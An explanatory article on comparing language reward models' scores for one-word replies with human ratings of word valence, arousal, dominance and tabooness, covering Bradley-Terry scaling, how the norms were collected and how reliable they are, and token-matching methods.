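# Reward model scores for single words compared with human ratings of valence, arousal and taboo

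## What a reward score and a word rating each measure

A reward model is a language model that developers have trained on human choices between replies, so that it outputs one score for a prompt and a reply. Developers use these scores to train chatbots. Affective norms, which are older, are average human ratings of single words. Psychologists collect them by asking many people to judge each word, for example on how pleasant it is. Since a single word can be a complete reply to a prompt, the same word can have both a reward score and a human rating.

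The word "love" has both a reward score and a human rating. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten openly available reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the whole reply. A token is a unit of text such as a word, a piece of a word, a symbol or a fragment of code. "Love" scored 4.344 in R-Gem-2B, a small reward model built on Google's Gemma 2, and 2.281 in R-Lla-3B, which the same developer built on Meta's Llama 3.2. Mohammad (2018), in *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, published pleasantness scores between 0 and 1, based on human ratings, for 20,007 English terms. "Love" scored 1.000, tied with "happy" and "happily" for the highest score.

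The three numbers for "love" are on unrelated scales, and the human rating measures something different from the two reward model scores, so they are not all estimates of how good love is.

### From pairs of replies to a score

To train a reward model, developers first show raters prompts, each with two replies from a language model, and ask them to pick the better reply. The developers' guidelines often ask for several qualities, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The reward model starts as a pretrained language model (its base model) and learns from the raters' choices how to score replies.

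The data contain no scores. Nobody writes down that a reply is worth 4.3; the rater only picks A or B. To get from picks to scores, developers typically use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

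During training, the model scores both replies in a pair, and the formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability for the choice the rater made. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose reply A scores 1 and reply B scores 0. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. In the second case, the training algorithm makes a larger adjustment to the model, to raise B's score relative to A's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

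The same formula works on the published scores for single words. In R-Gem-2B, "miracle" scored 3.859, which is 0.485 below "love", so the model in effect predicts that people would pick "love" over "miracle" 62% of the time. In R-Lla-3B, "freedom" scored 3.359 and "love" 2.281, so the model in effect predicts that people would pick "freedom" 75% of the time. These percentages are extrapolations, because raters probably never compared those particular one-word answers. Their accuracy depends on how well the model generalises from the comparisons it was trained on.

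Working out the percentage also helps avoid reading too much into a ranking. Christian and colleagues take R-Gem-2B's ranking of "miraculous" above "miracle" as a sign that the model puts emotional content ahead of grammar. But the scores differ by only 0.016, or 50.4% against 49.6%, which is effectively a tie. Their point still has some merit, because a good judge of replies should score the noun somewhat higher for fitting the question, and this model doesn't.

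### Why only differences count

Adding 10 to both scores in the formula doesn't change the result, because the 10 cancels. Training therefore doesn't determine where zero lies. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that the added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing any predicted preference between replies to the same prompt.

So a score of 4.344 means nothing on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against treating a single reward as the probability that a reply is correct, and says that getting such a probability requires a separate calibration step. Statisticians who fit the Bradley-Terry model to a fixed set of items usually set the zero point by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, makes the scores sum to zero. The ten reward models in the 2025 study share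 no such convention. For the "greatest thing" prompt, the average token scored −30.4 in one model and +16.6 in another.

This is why the two scores for "love" do not show that R-Gem-2B values love more than R-Lla-3B does. Rank is a safer guide. "Love" in lower case came fourth among roughly 256,000 tokens in R-Gem-2B and sixteenth among roughly 128,000 in R-Lla-3B. (Each vocabulary holds several versions of the word, with and without a capital or a leading space, and some of the higher places went to "LOVE" and "Love".)

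The sizes of score gaps cannot be compared between models either. In F-Lla-8B-v0.1, which is designed to treat several dimensions of human preference separately, the variance of all the scores was below 0.001. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, gaps that small would make almost every choice between two words close to a coin flip, even between a sensible answer and a scrap of code. This model's scores are probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale, so they can be used to rank words but not to calculate win percentages.

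In ordinary training data, both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so nothing ties the scores for one prompt to the scores for another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that theory does not require comparisons to stay within a single prompt, and that also collecting comparisons across prompts would give the model evidence about how the scales line up. Unless a developer has done so, it is best to compare words only within one model and one prompt.

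Differences between Bradley-Terry scores reflect whatever made raters choose as they did, including habits they would not defend on reflection. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a systematic liking for familiar formats or concise answers can fit the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly. When such a habit is stronger than the raters' considered judgment, the scores put the pair in the wrong order. *Lecture 8* of Nathan Lambert's course on training from human feedback adds that people's preferences have many dimensions and shift with context and framing, but are all reduced to one number.

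### What the score is for

A developer can use a reward model to train a chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the reward model as a proxy objective because it stands in for human judgments that would be too slow to collect for every reply.

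Developers also penalise the chatbot for drifting too far from where it started. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this training approximates:

new probability of a reply = (old probability × exp(β × reward)) / Z

The constant β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose β is 1 and a chatbot is equally likely to answer "love" or "freedom". Training on the scores from R-Lla-3B would then make "freedom" about 2.9 times as likely as "love", because their scores differ by 1.078 and exp(1.078) is about 2.9. Adding 10 to every score would multiply the exponentials and Z by the same factor, so the probabilities would not change. The missing zero point therefore doesn't matter for training, which is what reward models were built for, but it is a problem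 when someone compares the scores with another scale, such as word ratings.

### What people judge when they rate a word

Modern word ratings go back to the psychologist Charles Osgood. In the 1950s, he and his colleagues developed the semantic differential, which asked people to place words on scales between opposites, such as good–bad and heavy–light. They then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few dimensions that underlie many overlapping scales, and found evaluation (good–bad), potency (strong–weak) and activity (active–passive). Evaluation explained most of the variation. James Russell later found three similar dimensions in words for emotions, and current research uses his names for them. In *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, Plisiecki (2026) matches evaluation to valence, activity to arousal, and potency to dominance.

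Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a word is. "Banquet" has higher valence than "funeral".

Arousal is how calming or exciting a word is, and high-arousal words can be pleasant or horrible. The top three words for arousal in Mohammad's list are "abduction", "exorcism" and "homicide", while "siesta" and "napping" are at the bottom.

Dominance is the degree of power or control associated with a word. "Powerful" and "leadership" score near the top, and "frail" and "weak" score near the bottom.

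Researchers word the question differently. In *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013) asked people to rate "how you felt while reading each word" on a scale from 1 to 9. Mohammad asked people which of four words they associate most, and which least, with happiness, pleasure and similar states. The difference may be slight for valence, since words that people associate with happiness tend to be pleasant to read. It could matter more for dominance. Someone reading "dictator" might feel controlled, which would count as low dominance under the first wording, but associate the word with power, which would count as high dominance under the second.

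*Taboo language across the globe* (Sulpizio, Günther and colleagues, 2024) defines two further ratings. Tabooness is how unacceptable it is to use a word in most social situations, and offensiveness is how offensive the rater personally finds it. The two ratings had an average correlation of 0.71 among the taboo words studied in 17 countries, but they differ for words like "sex", which is taboo in some settings but which few people find offensive.

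A word can be taboo without being unpleasant. Roest, Visser and Zeelenberg (2017), in *Dutch taboo norms*, had students rate 672 Dutch words and found that taboo words mostly had low valence, but some words about sex scored high on both tabooness and valence. A reward model that gave every taboo word a low score would therefore agree with the tabooness ratings but disagree with the valence ratings on those sexual words.

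### A feeling about a word and the quality of a reply

Reward scores are hard to compare with human word ratings mainly because the two measure different things. A person rating valence answers something like "how does this word make you feel?", while a reward score estimates how good a reply is to a particular prompt.

A word has one valence rating in a given set of norms, but its reward score depends on the prompt. Christian and colleagues (the 2025 study) also had the ten models score replies to a prompt asking for the worst thing ever, and this time words with negative sentiment tended to score higher. When they searched R-Gem-2B for high-scoring two-token replies to that prompt, one result was "despair" followed by a formatting mark, at 3.402. "Despair" is a good answer to that prompt, but it is an unpleasant word whatever the prompt is.

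Some replies are good or bad for reasons that have little to do with feeling. "Depends" scored well as an answer to both the best-thing and the worst-thing prompts, presumably because a noncommittal answer is reasonable for either. The lowest-scoring token in R-Lla-3B for the "greatest thing" prompt was ".assertFalse", a piece of programming code that is useless as an answer, though most people would have no feelings about it.

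Of the five human ratings, tabooness is arguably the most similar to a reward score, because it reflects whether a word is acceptable to say and not only how the word feels. But tabooness covers social situations in general, while a reward score is specific to one prompt.

A valence rating summarises people's judgments of the word itself. A reward score for a single word is a prediction by a model trained on raters' choices between replies, which the raters made while following a developer's guidelines. If the two conflict for a word, the cause might be the prompt, the guidelines, the raters' habits, or poor extrapolation from training data that never covered the word.

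None of this makes the comparison pointless, but it does affect how to approach the three questions that the comparison raises.

When a prompt asks for the greatest thing ever, there is good reason to expect reward scores to rise with valence, since pleasant things make better answers. There is much less reason to expect a simple relationship with arousal, since "thrill" and "homicide" are both high in arousal.

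Some gaps between reward scores and word ratings should arise because people rate the feeling a word gives them, while reward models score the word as a reply. Others need a different explanation. For example, the two models that scored "love" at the start of this section came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but one gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the other to versions of "Freedom".

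When the prompt is a request for something great, a reward model might score pleasant words highly because it has learned human values, or only because those words fit the request. A correlation with valence ratings on that one prompt is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

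## How people's ratings of words are collected and how reliable they are

Researchers collect word ratings in two main ways. They show people one word at a time and ask them to rate it on a scale, or they show several words together and ask which has the most and which the least of some quality. Both methods produce one number per word, but the number means something different in each.

### Rating one word at a time

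The oldest English norms still in wide use are the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW), which Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang published in 1999. According to *Joint Emotion Label Space Modelling for Affect Lexica* (2019), people rated 1,034 words for valence, arousal and dominance on a 9-point scale under laboratory conditions. The list is long enough for a small experiment, but a reward model's vocabulary contains many more English words.

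The 2013 norms by Warriner and colleagues cover 13,915 lemmas, or dictionary forms ("sing" but not "sang"). The list includes nearly all of ANEW, and most of the rest are frequent words from film subtitles that at least 70% of people in an earlier study knew. In spring 2012 the researchers recruited U.S. residents as raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each rater judged a list of about 350 words on one dimension, which took about 14 minutes and paid 75 cents. In all, 1,827 people supplied usable ratings, and most words received between 18 and 30 ratings on each dimension.

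For valence, the instructions described one end of the scale as feeling happy, pleased or hopeful, and the other as feeling unhappy, annoyed or bored. For arousal, one end was feeling, for example, excited or jittery, and the other was feeling relaxed or sleepy. Raters were told to work fast and give their first reaction. Every list opened with ten words that spanned the range, from "jail" to "free" for valence and from "statue" to "sex" for arousal, so that raters knew what to expect.

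The valence scale ran from 1 (happy) to 9 (unhappy), and some people evidently read it backwards, since they appeared to say that "jail" made them very happy. About 9% of the completed lists, across all three dimensions, correlated negatively with the average ratings. The researchers reversed the ratings in those lists and discarded any that still correlated only weakly with the average. They also reversed the valence and arousal scales, so in the published norms a high number means pleasant or exciting.

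*Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) gives examples from the extremes of these norms. "Pedophile" and "rapist" have valence ratings of about 1.3, and "happiness" and "vacation" about 8.5. "Grain", "calm" and "dull" are among the words rated lowest for arousal, and "sex", "gun" and "insanity" are among the highest.

### Picking the most and the least from a set

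Two people who feel the same about a word may use different parts of a rating scale, and one person may be inconsistent from one word to the next. Best-worst scaling avoids these problems by not asking raters for numbers.

Hollis and Westbury (2018), in *When is best-worst best?*, give the example of a rater who sees "mold", "love", "soup" and "phone" and picks the most and least pleasant. If the rater picks "love" as most pleasant and "mold" as least, those two answers give the order of five of the six pairs, all except "soup" and "phone". If "phone" also appears in a set with "bladder", "balloon" and "glasses", it links the two sets. Researchers can then start to place "balloon" relative to "love", although nobody saw the two words together.

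For the 2018 NRC VAD lexicon (named after the National Research Council Canada, and valence, arousal and dominance), Mohammad arranged 20,007 terms into 40,014 sets of four. Each term appeared in eight sets and at least six people judged each set, which makes 48 judgments per term on each dimension. He then calculated:

score = (times chosen as most − times chosen as least) / times judged

Suppose raters chose a word as most pleasant in 30 of its 48 judgments and as least pleasant in 2. Its score would be (30 − 2)/48, or about 0.58, on a scale from −1 to 1. Mohammad converted these scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The three terms with the lowest valence were "toxic" (0.008), "nightmare" (0.005) and "shit" (0.000).

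Best-worst scaling data resemble the data used to train a reward model. If each set had only two words, raters would simply pick the better one, as people do when they compare two chatbot replies. Both kinds of score are also limited by having no natural zero.

Best-worst scores therefore depend on which other words are on the list. If people judged the tabooness of 200 swear words, the mildest would score close to 0, because raters would keep choosing it as the least taboo. The same word would score close to 1 on a list of kitchen utensils. Sulpizio and colleagues added ordinary words to their lists of taboo words partly for this reason, and they warn against comparing scores directly between languages. The problem is smaller for the NRC VAD lexicon because its list is long and varied, but a score of 0.5 still need not mean that people find a word neutral.

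List effects can also change ratings on ordinary scales. In the Dutch taboo norms, where nearly a third of the words were taboo, Roest and colleagues found much lower arousal ratings than an earlier study of 4,300 Dutch words had found on the same 7-point scale. The average fell from 4.65 to 3.87 for taboo words and from 3.95 to 2.39 for neutral ones. Roest and colleagues suggest that raters got used to the taboo words, or that questions about tabooness made the words less surprising. The larger drop for neutral words also fits a simple contrast effect, since neutral words probably seem calmer next to taboo ones.

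In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) compared the two methods using the same total number of judgments. Best-worst scaling gave significantly more reliable scores, and its advantage was clearest with about five judgments per item or fewer.

Hollis and Westbury collected best-worst ratings for the ANEW words and tested how well they predicted the time people take to recognise a string of letters as a real word. Their arousal ratings correlated at 0.16 with recognition times, compared with 0.04 for the 2013 norms. For valence, the two methods performed almost identically, though the rating scale had slightly smaller prediction errors. The case for best-worst scaling is therefore stronger for arousal than for valence.

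The NRC VAD lexicon no longer uses this method for new entries. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) added about 25,000 words and 10,000 phrases, for a total of 55,001 entries. Mohammad asked raters to place each new term on a 7-point scale from −3 ("very negative feelings") to 3 ("very positive feelings"), choosing the answers that most English speakers would agree with. The larger lexicon therefore combines relative scores for the older words with scale ratings for the newer entries, and anyone who uses all of it should check that the two sets of scores are comparable.

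### Collecting ratings of taboo words

General word lists are a poor source of taboo words, so researchers have collected them separately. Sulpizio and colleagues first asked 1,046 people in 17 countries, speaking 13 languages, to write down every taboo word they could think of. Each of the 18 laboratories kept the words that at least 3% of its participants listed, up to 252, and added half as many ordinary words.

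New groups then judged the words by best-worst scaling. They rated six qualities, including valence, arousal, tabooness and offensiveness, by picking the highest and lowest words from sets of six. Picking the most and least taboo words, for example, shows which word is more taboo in nine of the fifteen possible pairs. For each quality, 455 people took part and each word appeared in 30 different sets.

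Slurs against social groups and words about sex dominated the top of the lists almost everywhere. Blasphemies were among the 20 most taboo or offensive words only in Italy.

For the Dutch norms, Roest and colleagues used a more traditional method. They chose the 672 words themselves, 202 of them taboo, and sent them in a spreadsheet to psychology students in Rotterdam. The task took about four hours, and they kept the ratings of 87 students. Everyone rated how taboo each word was in general, how taboo it was to them personally and how insulting it was. Half also rated valence and the other half arousal.

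Kristin Janschewitz published ratings of taboo and ordinary English words in 2008, including their tabooness, offensiveness, valence and arousal. Roest and colleagues report that her valence ratings correlated with ANEW's at 0.94, but her arousal ratings at only 0.72.

### How consistent the ratings are

Researchers usually check a set of norms by measuring its split-half reliability. They divide the ratings at random into two halves, calculate a score for every word from each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the halves agree perfectly, and 0 means the ratings are noise.

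| Norms | Judgments per word | Valence | Arousal | Tabooness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warriner and colleagues | about 20 ratings | 0.91 | 0.69 | – |
| NRC VAD, 2018 | 48 best-worst judgments | 0.95 | 0.90 | – |
| NRC VAD, 2025 additions | about 8 ratings | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
| Roest and colleagues | 43 or 44 ratings (87 for tabooness) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Sulpizio and colleagues, average across laboratories | 30 sets of six | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

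Arousal is less reliable than valence in every row, and less reliable than tabooness in both studies that measured tabooness. People seem to agree more about how nice or how rude a word is than about how exciting it is.

Comparing reliability figures between word lists is riskier. In the 2018 lexicon, the same sets of four words went into both halves. If a word landed in sets with unusually pleasant neighbours, its rating would be too low by the same amount in both halves, so the error would not lower the reliability figure. The Dutch list deliberately included many strongly emotional words alongside neutral ones, and a wide spread of ratings tends to raise any correlation.

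Mohammad's 2025 arousal ratings had a reliability of 0.98, compared with only 0.69 for Warriner and colleagues' 2013 ratings, even though he collected about eight ratings per word and they collected about 20. Differences in procedure probably explain much of the gap. Mohammad mixed in test questions with known answers, corrected raters immediately when they got some of these wrong, and discarded the ratings of anyone who scored below 80%. He also asked what most English speakers would say, while Warriner and colleagues asked people how they felt. The higher reliability may mean that people know which words are considered exciting, even if those words don't excite all of them.

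Agreement between separate studies is a tougher test, because it also exposes differences in method:

| Studies compared | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch taboo norms and earlier Dutch norms | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Hollis and Westbury and Warriner and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Janschewitz and ANEW | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| NRC VAD (2018) and Warriner and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.62 |

The last pair agrees least, perhaps partly because Mohammad worded his instructions differently from the 2013 ones, while Hollis and Westbury modelled theirs on them. For dominance, the correlation between the 2018 lexicon and the 2013 norms was only 0.33, which suggests that the two studies measured rather different things. Mohammad suspects that many of the 2013 raters did not fully understand how dominance differs from valence, because their ratings of the two correlated at 0.72, compared with 0.49 in his own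 data.

Random error in ratings weakens their correlation with other measures. A reward model could be quite sensitive to arousal and its scores could still correlate only weakly with the 2013 arousal ratings, although statisticians can partly correct for the error.

### AFINN and BING

The 2025 study of ten reward models by Christian, Kirk and colleagues used two sentiment lexicons, AFINN and BING, which were made quite differently from the norms above.

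Finn Årup Nielsen made AFINN to analyse posts on Twitter. He scored its roughly 2,500 words himself, using whole numbers from −5 to 5. Because he was the only rater, AFINN has no split-half reliability. Nielsen started from a set of obscene words and a few positive ones, and he usually gave strong obscenities −4 or −5. AFINN therefore mixes unpleasantness with social unacceptability to some degree, so if a reward model penalised swearing for its own sake, its scores would appear to track sentiment when compared with AFINN.

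The BING word list is named after Bing Liu, who created it with Minqing Hu to analyse customer reviews. It marks about 6,800 words as either positive or negative, with no degrees, so "good" and "magnificent" count the same. Hu and Liu started with a small set of adjectives they already knew to be positive or negative. They then used WordNet, a database of relations between words, to give synonyms the same label and antonyms the opposite one. The list grew over the following years.

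Both lexicons leave out nearly all neutral words. That makes high agreement easier to reach, since telling "delight" from "disaster" is much easier than ranking "table", "cloud" and "Tuesday". The lexicons are good enough to show whether a reward model generally scores positive words higher than negative ones. For finer questions, such as how much higher it scores very pleasant words than mildly pleasant ones, norms from many raters are a better standard.

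### How pleasantness, intensity and taboo are connected

People tend to rate very pleasant and very unpleasant words as more arousing than neutral ones, so arousal plotted against valence forms a U. In the 2013 norms, the correlation between valence and arousal was 0.27 among pleasant words and −0.29 among unpleasant ones.

A straight line can almost completely miss the U-shaped relation between valence and arousal. For the non-taboo words in the Dutch norms, Roest and colleagues found that a straight line through valence explained 3% of the variation in arousal, while a curve explained 64%. Among taboo words alone, the figures were 20% and 57%. Sulpizio and colleagues also found a U-shaped relation overall, for both taboo and ordinary words, though its shape varied between languages.

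Suppose a reward model scored words purely by their valence. High-arousal words would receive some of the highest scores and some of the lowest, so the overall correlation between reward and arousal could be close to zero. But scores would tend to rise with arousal among pleasant words and fall with it among unpleasant ones. To find out whether arousal has its own effect, researchers need to compare words that are about equally pleasant.

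Taboo words are useful for that comparison because they can be exciting without being strongly pleasant or unpleasant. In the Dutch norms, 62 of the 68 words with middling valence (between 3 and 5 out of 7) and arousal above 3 were taboo.

On average, taboo words are less pleasant and more arousing than other words. Sulpizio and colleagues built a statistical model to distinguish the taboo words on their lists from the ordinary ones, and low valence and high arousal were by far the strongest predictors that a word was taboo. Using these and three weaker predictors, including how often a word appears in writing, the model classified 86% of the words correctly, compared with 66% if it had called every word taboo. The data don't show whether people avoid certain words because they are unpleasant, or whether the words become unpleasant because children are punished for saying them.

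The more taboo a word is, the rarer it tends to be in written text. The number of participants who came up with a taboo word had almost no correlation (0.03) with how often it appears in writing, so the rarity is not because people forget such words. Sulpizio and colleagues point out that this rarity matters for language models, which need many examples of a word to learn about it.

Tabooness and offensiveness ratings correlate at 0.71, so they share about half of their variation. Offensiveness depends more on how unpleasant a word is, and tabooness more on how arousing it is. "Dick" was rated about equally taboo in five English-speaking countries, but its offensiveness varied a lot between them. A reward model's scores could correlate much more strongly with one of these ratings than with the other.

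The standard ratings of valence, arousal and dominance, even combined, miss much of a word's meaning. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) reports that words for anger, fear and disgust do not fall into separate regions when plotted on these three ratings. If a reward model gave words for anger lower scores than words for fear, the ratings might not explain the difference.

### Whose ratings they are

Most of the large English norms come from young adults who do paid tasks online. In the 2013 study, all raters lived in the United States and more than half were 30 or younger. In 2018, Mohammad recruited native English speakers from around the world, but among the 55% who answered questions about themselves, 63% were men and 70% were 35 or younger. For the 2025 additions, the raters' average age was 34, and about 95% lived in the United States.

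Raters' age and gender probably make little difference for most words. In the 2018 study, pairs of raters over 35 agreed with each other on 57.6% of valence judgments, compared with 56.1% for younger pairs, and the gaps between men and women were even smaller. In the 2013 norms, no more than about 200 of the 13,915 words showed clear differences between groups on any dimension. But the differences between men and women were concentrated in words about sex, violence and other taboo subjects, and men tended to rate taboo and sexual words as more pleasant than women did.

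In the Dutch study, women gave taboo words an average tabooness of 3.71 out of 7 and men 3.37, but their ratings put the words in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.97). Sulpizio and colleagues found no systematic difference between men's and women's ratings, but they used best-worst scaling, which can only reveal differences in order, so the scores would look the same even if women found every word slightly more offensive than men did.

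Ratings also depend on whether researchers ask for a personal view or a general one. In the Dutch study, religious and non-religious students gave taboo words similar average ratings for general tabooness (3.69 and 3.57) but differed more on how taboo the words were to them personally (3.41 and 2.68). Only 18 of the students were religious, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it makes sense that people with different values can agree about what society disapproves of.

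People who volunteer to read hundreds of obscenities may be less bothered by them than most people are. Sulpizio and colleagues warn that the general population may find the words more taboo and offensive than their participants did.

Ratings also become outdated, because the numbers in a lexicon stay fixed while people's associations change. Mohammad notes that relationships between people of different races have lost much of their negative association over the past century. He also cautions that ratings of words for social groups can reflect the raters' prejudices. When a reward model's score for such a word differs from the norms, the error may be in the norms.

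### Ratings that a computer has predicted

People have rated only part of the vocabulary, so researchers have used computers to estimate ratings for other words. In 2012, Yves Bestgen and Nadja Vincze estimated ratings for 17,350 words by finding the 30 ANEW words closest in meaning to each one and combining those words' ratings. The estimates correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for valence and 0.56 for arousal.

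*Learning and Evaluating Emotion Lexicons for 91 Languages* (2020) extended prediction to many more languages. Valence was again the easiest rating to predict and arousal the hardest. Yet in four of six comparisons for arousal, the predictions agreed with a set of human ratings better than two sets of human ratings agreed with each other. Predictions can do this because they smooth out the random error in individual ratings, but they still repeat any mistake that the human raters share. The paper treats such results as a sign of "superhuman reliability", which doesn't mean that the predictions capture how exciting a word is better than people do.

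Some lists for other languages involve no new ratings. *The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon* (Mohammad, 2018) has versions in over 100 languages, made by translating the English words with Google Translate. The scores in the French version, for example, are English speakers' judgments of the English words.

More recently, researchers have asked language models for ratings directly. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions*, for example, used GPT-4o to rate phrases. Predicted ratings like these are a poor standard for judging a reward model, because a reward model is itself built from a language model. If both models learned from similar text, their scores could agree for that reason, even if people would rate the words differently.

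## How to score words with a reward model and match them to the ratings

To get a reward score for each word, Christian and colleagues scored every token in a model's vocabulary. The method, now known as exhaustive token search, has five steps:

1. Choose a prompt that calls for a very short reply, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
2. Enter the prompt as a user's message and one token from the model's vocabulary as the whole reply.
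3. Run the reward model and record the score.
4. Do the same for every other token, which means about 256,000 runs for a model built on Gemma 2 and 128,000 for one built on Llama 3.
5. Sort the tokens by score.

Scoring every possible reply is feasible only because each reply is a single token. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion two-token replies. For longer replies, Christian and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm other researchers had designed to find text that defeats a chatbot's safety training. It starts with filler text and repeatedly swaps in tokens that should raise the score. This finds some very high-scoring replies but doesn't produce a complete ranking.

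Someone who only wants to compare a model with the 2013 norms could score just those 13,915 words. Scoring every token also shows how a word ranks among all one-token replies, and it turns up answers that nobody would have thought to test. For example, one of R-Gem-2B's ten highest-scoring tokens was "sonder", which the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

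Software faults can corrupt the scores, so a useful check is to score several copies of the same reply in one batch and see whether the scores match. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a fault in code that processed inputs in batches, and a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) that wrongly cut off the end of the input. With one-word replies, the tokenizer fault could delete the word being tested.

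### The ten reward models

Christian and colleagues chose their models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, as it stood on January 14, 2025. They took nine from the top twenty, plus the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters, which was in 31st place. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

| Model | Developer | Base model | Parameters (billions) | Mean score | Standard deviation | Skewness |
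|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-Gem-27B | nicolinho | Gemma 2 | 27 | 1.88 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| S-Gem-27B-v0.2 | Skywork | Gemma 2 | 27 | −9.27 | 1.01 | 0.07 |
| S-Gem-27B | Skywork | Gemma 2 | 27 | −30.42 | 3.46 | 0.88 |
| S-Lla-8B-v0.2 | Skywork | Llama 3.1 | 8 | −18.70 | 2.39 | 1.12 |
| N-Lla-8B | nicolinho | Llama 3.1 | 8 | 16.61 | 3.09 | 1.13 |
| L-Lla-8B | LxzGordon | Llama 3.1 | 8 | −0.14 | 0.18 | 1.76 |
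| R-Lla-8B | Ray2333 | Llama 3 | 8 | −14.24 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| R-Lla-3B | Ray2333 | Llama 3.2 | 3 | −6.78 | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| F-Lla-8B-v0.1 | RLHFlow | Llama 3 | 8 | 0.03 | below 0.04 | 1.06 |
| R-Gem-2B | Ray2333 | Gemma 2 | 2 | −5.28 | 1.40 | 1.46 |

The last three columns summarize the scores for the "greatest thing" prompt across the tokens all the models share. Positive skewness means most tokens score low and a few score far above the rest.

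Six of the ten models come from two developers, and models with the same developer or base model tend to rank tokens similarly. A pattern that appears in nine of the ten is therefore weaker evidence than the same pattern in nine unrelated models.

### From one prompt to 54

A ranking from a single prompt could depend on the prompt's exact wording. In 2025, Christian and colleagues also tried "the best thing ever", and its scores correlated highly with those for "the greatest thing ever" in all ten models.

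In their 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues used 54 prompts, half asking for something good and half for something bad. They looked up the ranks of words from two psychological dictionaries, one with 263 words about agency and communion and the other with 2,040 words about moral values. For each reward model and prompt, they calculated the median rank of the words in each category. They then fitted a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that accounts for dependence among the 54 results from each reward model.

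Anyone who combines scores from different prompts should first rank or standardise them within each prompt, because the zero point can shift between prompts.

Researchers can't simply reverse the scores for negative prompts and average them with the rest, because many tokens, including fragments of code, are bad answers to both the "best" and the "worst" question. Christian and colleagues therefore also listed tokens by the sum of their scores for "best" and "worst", and by the difference. The difference is probably the fairer measure to compare with valence, because subtracting removes much of what makes a token a good or bad reply to any question.

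### Matching tokens to rated words

Matching a list of tokens to a list of rated words involves several decisions, and each can change the result.

R-Gem-2B's 22 highest-scoring tokens cover only nine different words, because most of the words appear in several forms. Keeping every form would count "love" several times and make the sample look larger than it is.

A word's form, such as its capitalisation, also affects its score. In R-Lla-3B, "LOVE" scored 3.250 and "love" 2.281, a gap that implies people would choose the capitals 72% of the time. Taking the highest score for each word would favour words with many forms. Averaging over all the forms is a sensible default, and Christian and colleagues did this for "love" and "freedom" in one analysis in their 2026 study.

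Many tokens are pieces of words. When the 2026 study compared the tokens two chatbots would use to begin an answer, "Cur", "Har" and "Wis" ranked high, probably as the beginnings of "Curiosity", "Harmony" and "Wisdom". These are easy to discard because they have no ratings, but fragments that are also words are harder to spot. For example, the token for "Path" may also have started longer words in the model's training data, which could affect its score.

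**Code.** Code tokens have no human ratings either, so they drop out of the comparison. In R-Lla-3B, that removes 18 of the 22 lowest-scoring tokens, so the comparison reveals little about what this model scores lowest. Stripping punctuation to match more tokens to ratings can create false matches. For example, ".life" scored 3.000 in R-Lla-3B, but it probably comes from code or web addresses and shouldn't count as another copy of "life".

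Exhaustive token search misses any word that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. These are mostly rarer words, and Warriner and colleagues found that rarer words tend to be less pleasant (valence and log frequency correlated at 0.18). The matched words are therefore probably a little more pleasant, on average, than the full set of rated words.

A reward model can still score a word that is split into several tokens if the word is treated as a normal reply, but the extra tokens may affect the score. In R-Gem-2B, "LOVE" with marks for bold type scored 9.047, and a "LOVE" token alone scored 4.562. That difference is larger than the gap between "love" and an average token in some other models. All replies should at least have the same punctuation and formatting, and it also helps to check whether words with more tokens score differently from equally pleasant words with one.

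Ranks aren't directly comparable between models with vocabularies of different sizes, because a rank of 1,000 means something different among 128,000 tokens than among 256,000. Researchers can convert ranks to percentiles or keep only the tokens the models share. One comparison of Llama and Gemma models in the 2026 study covered 85,517 shared tokens, about two-thirds of Llama's vocabulary and a third of Gemma's. In another, only 82 nouns from the dictionary of agency and communion appeared in lower case in both vocabularies.

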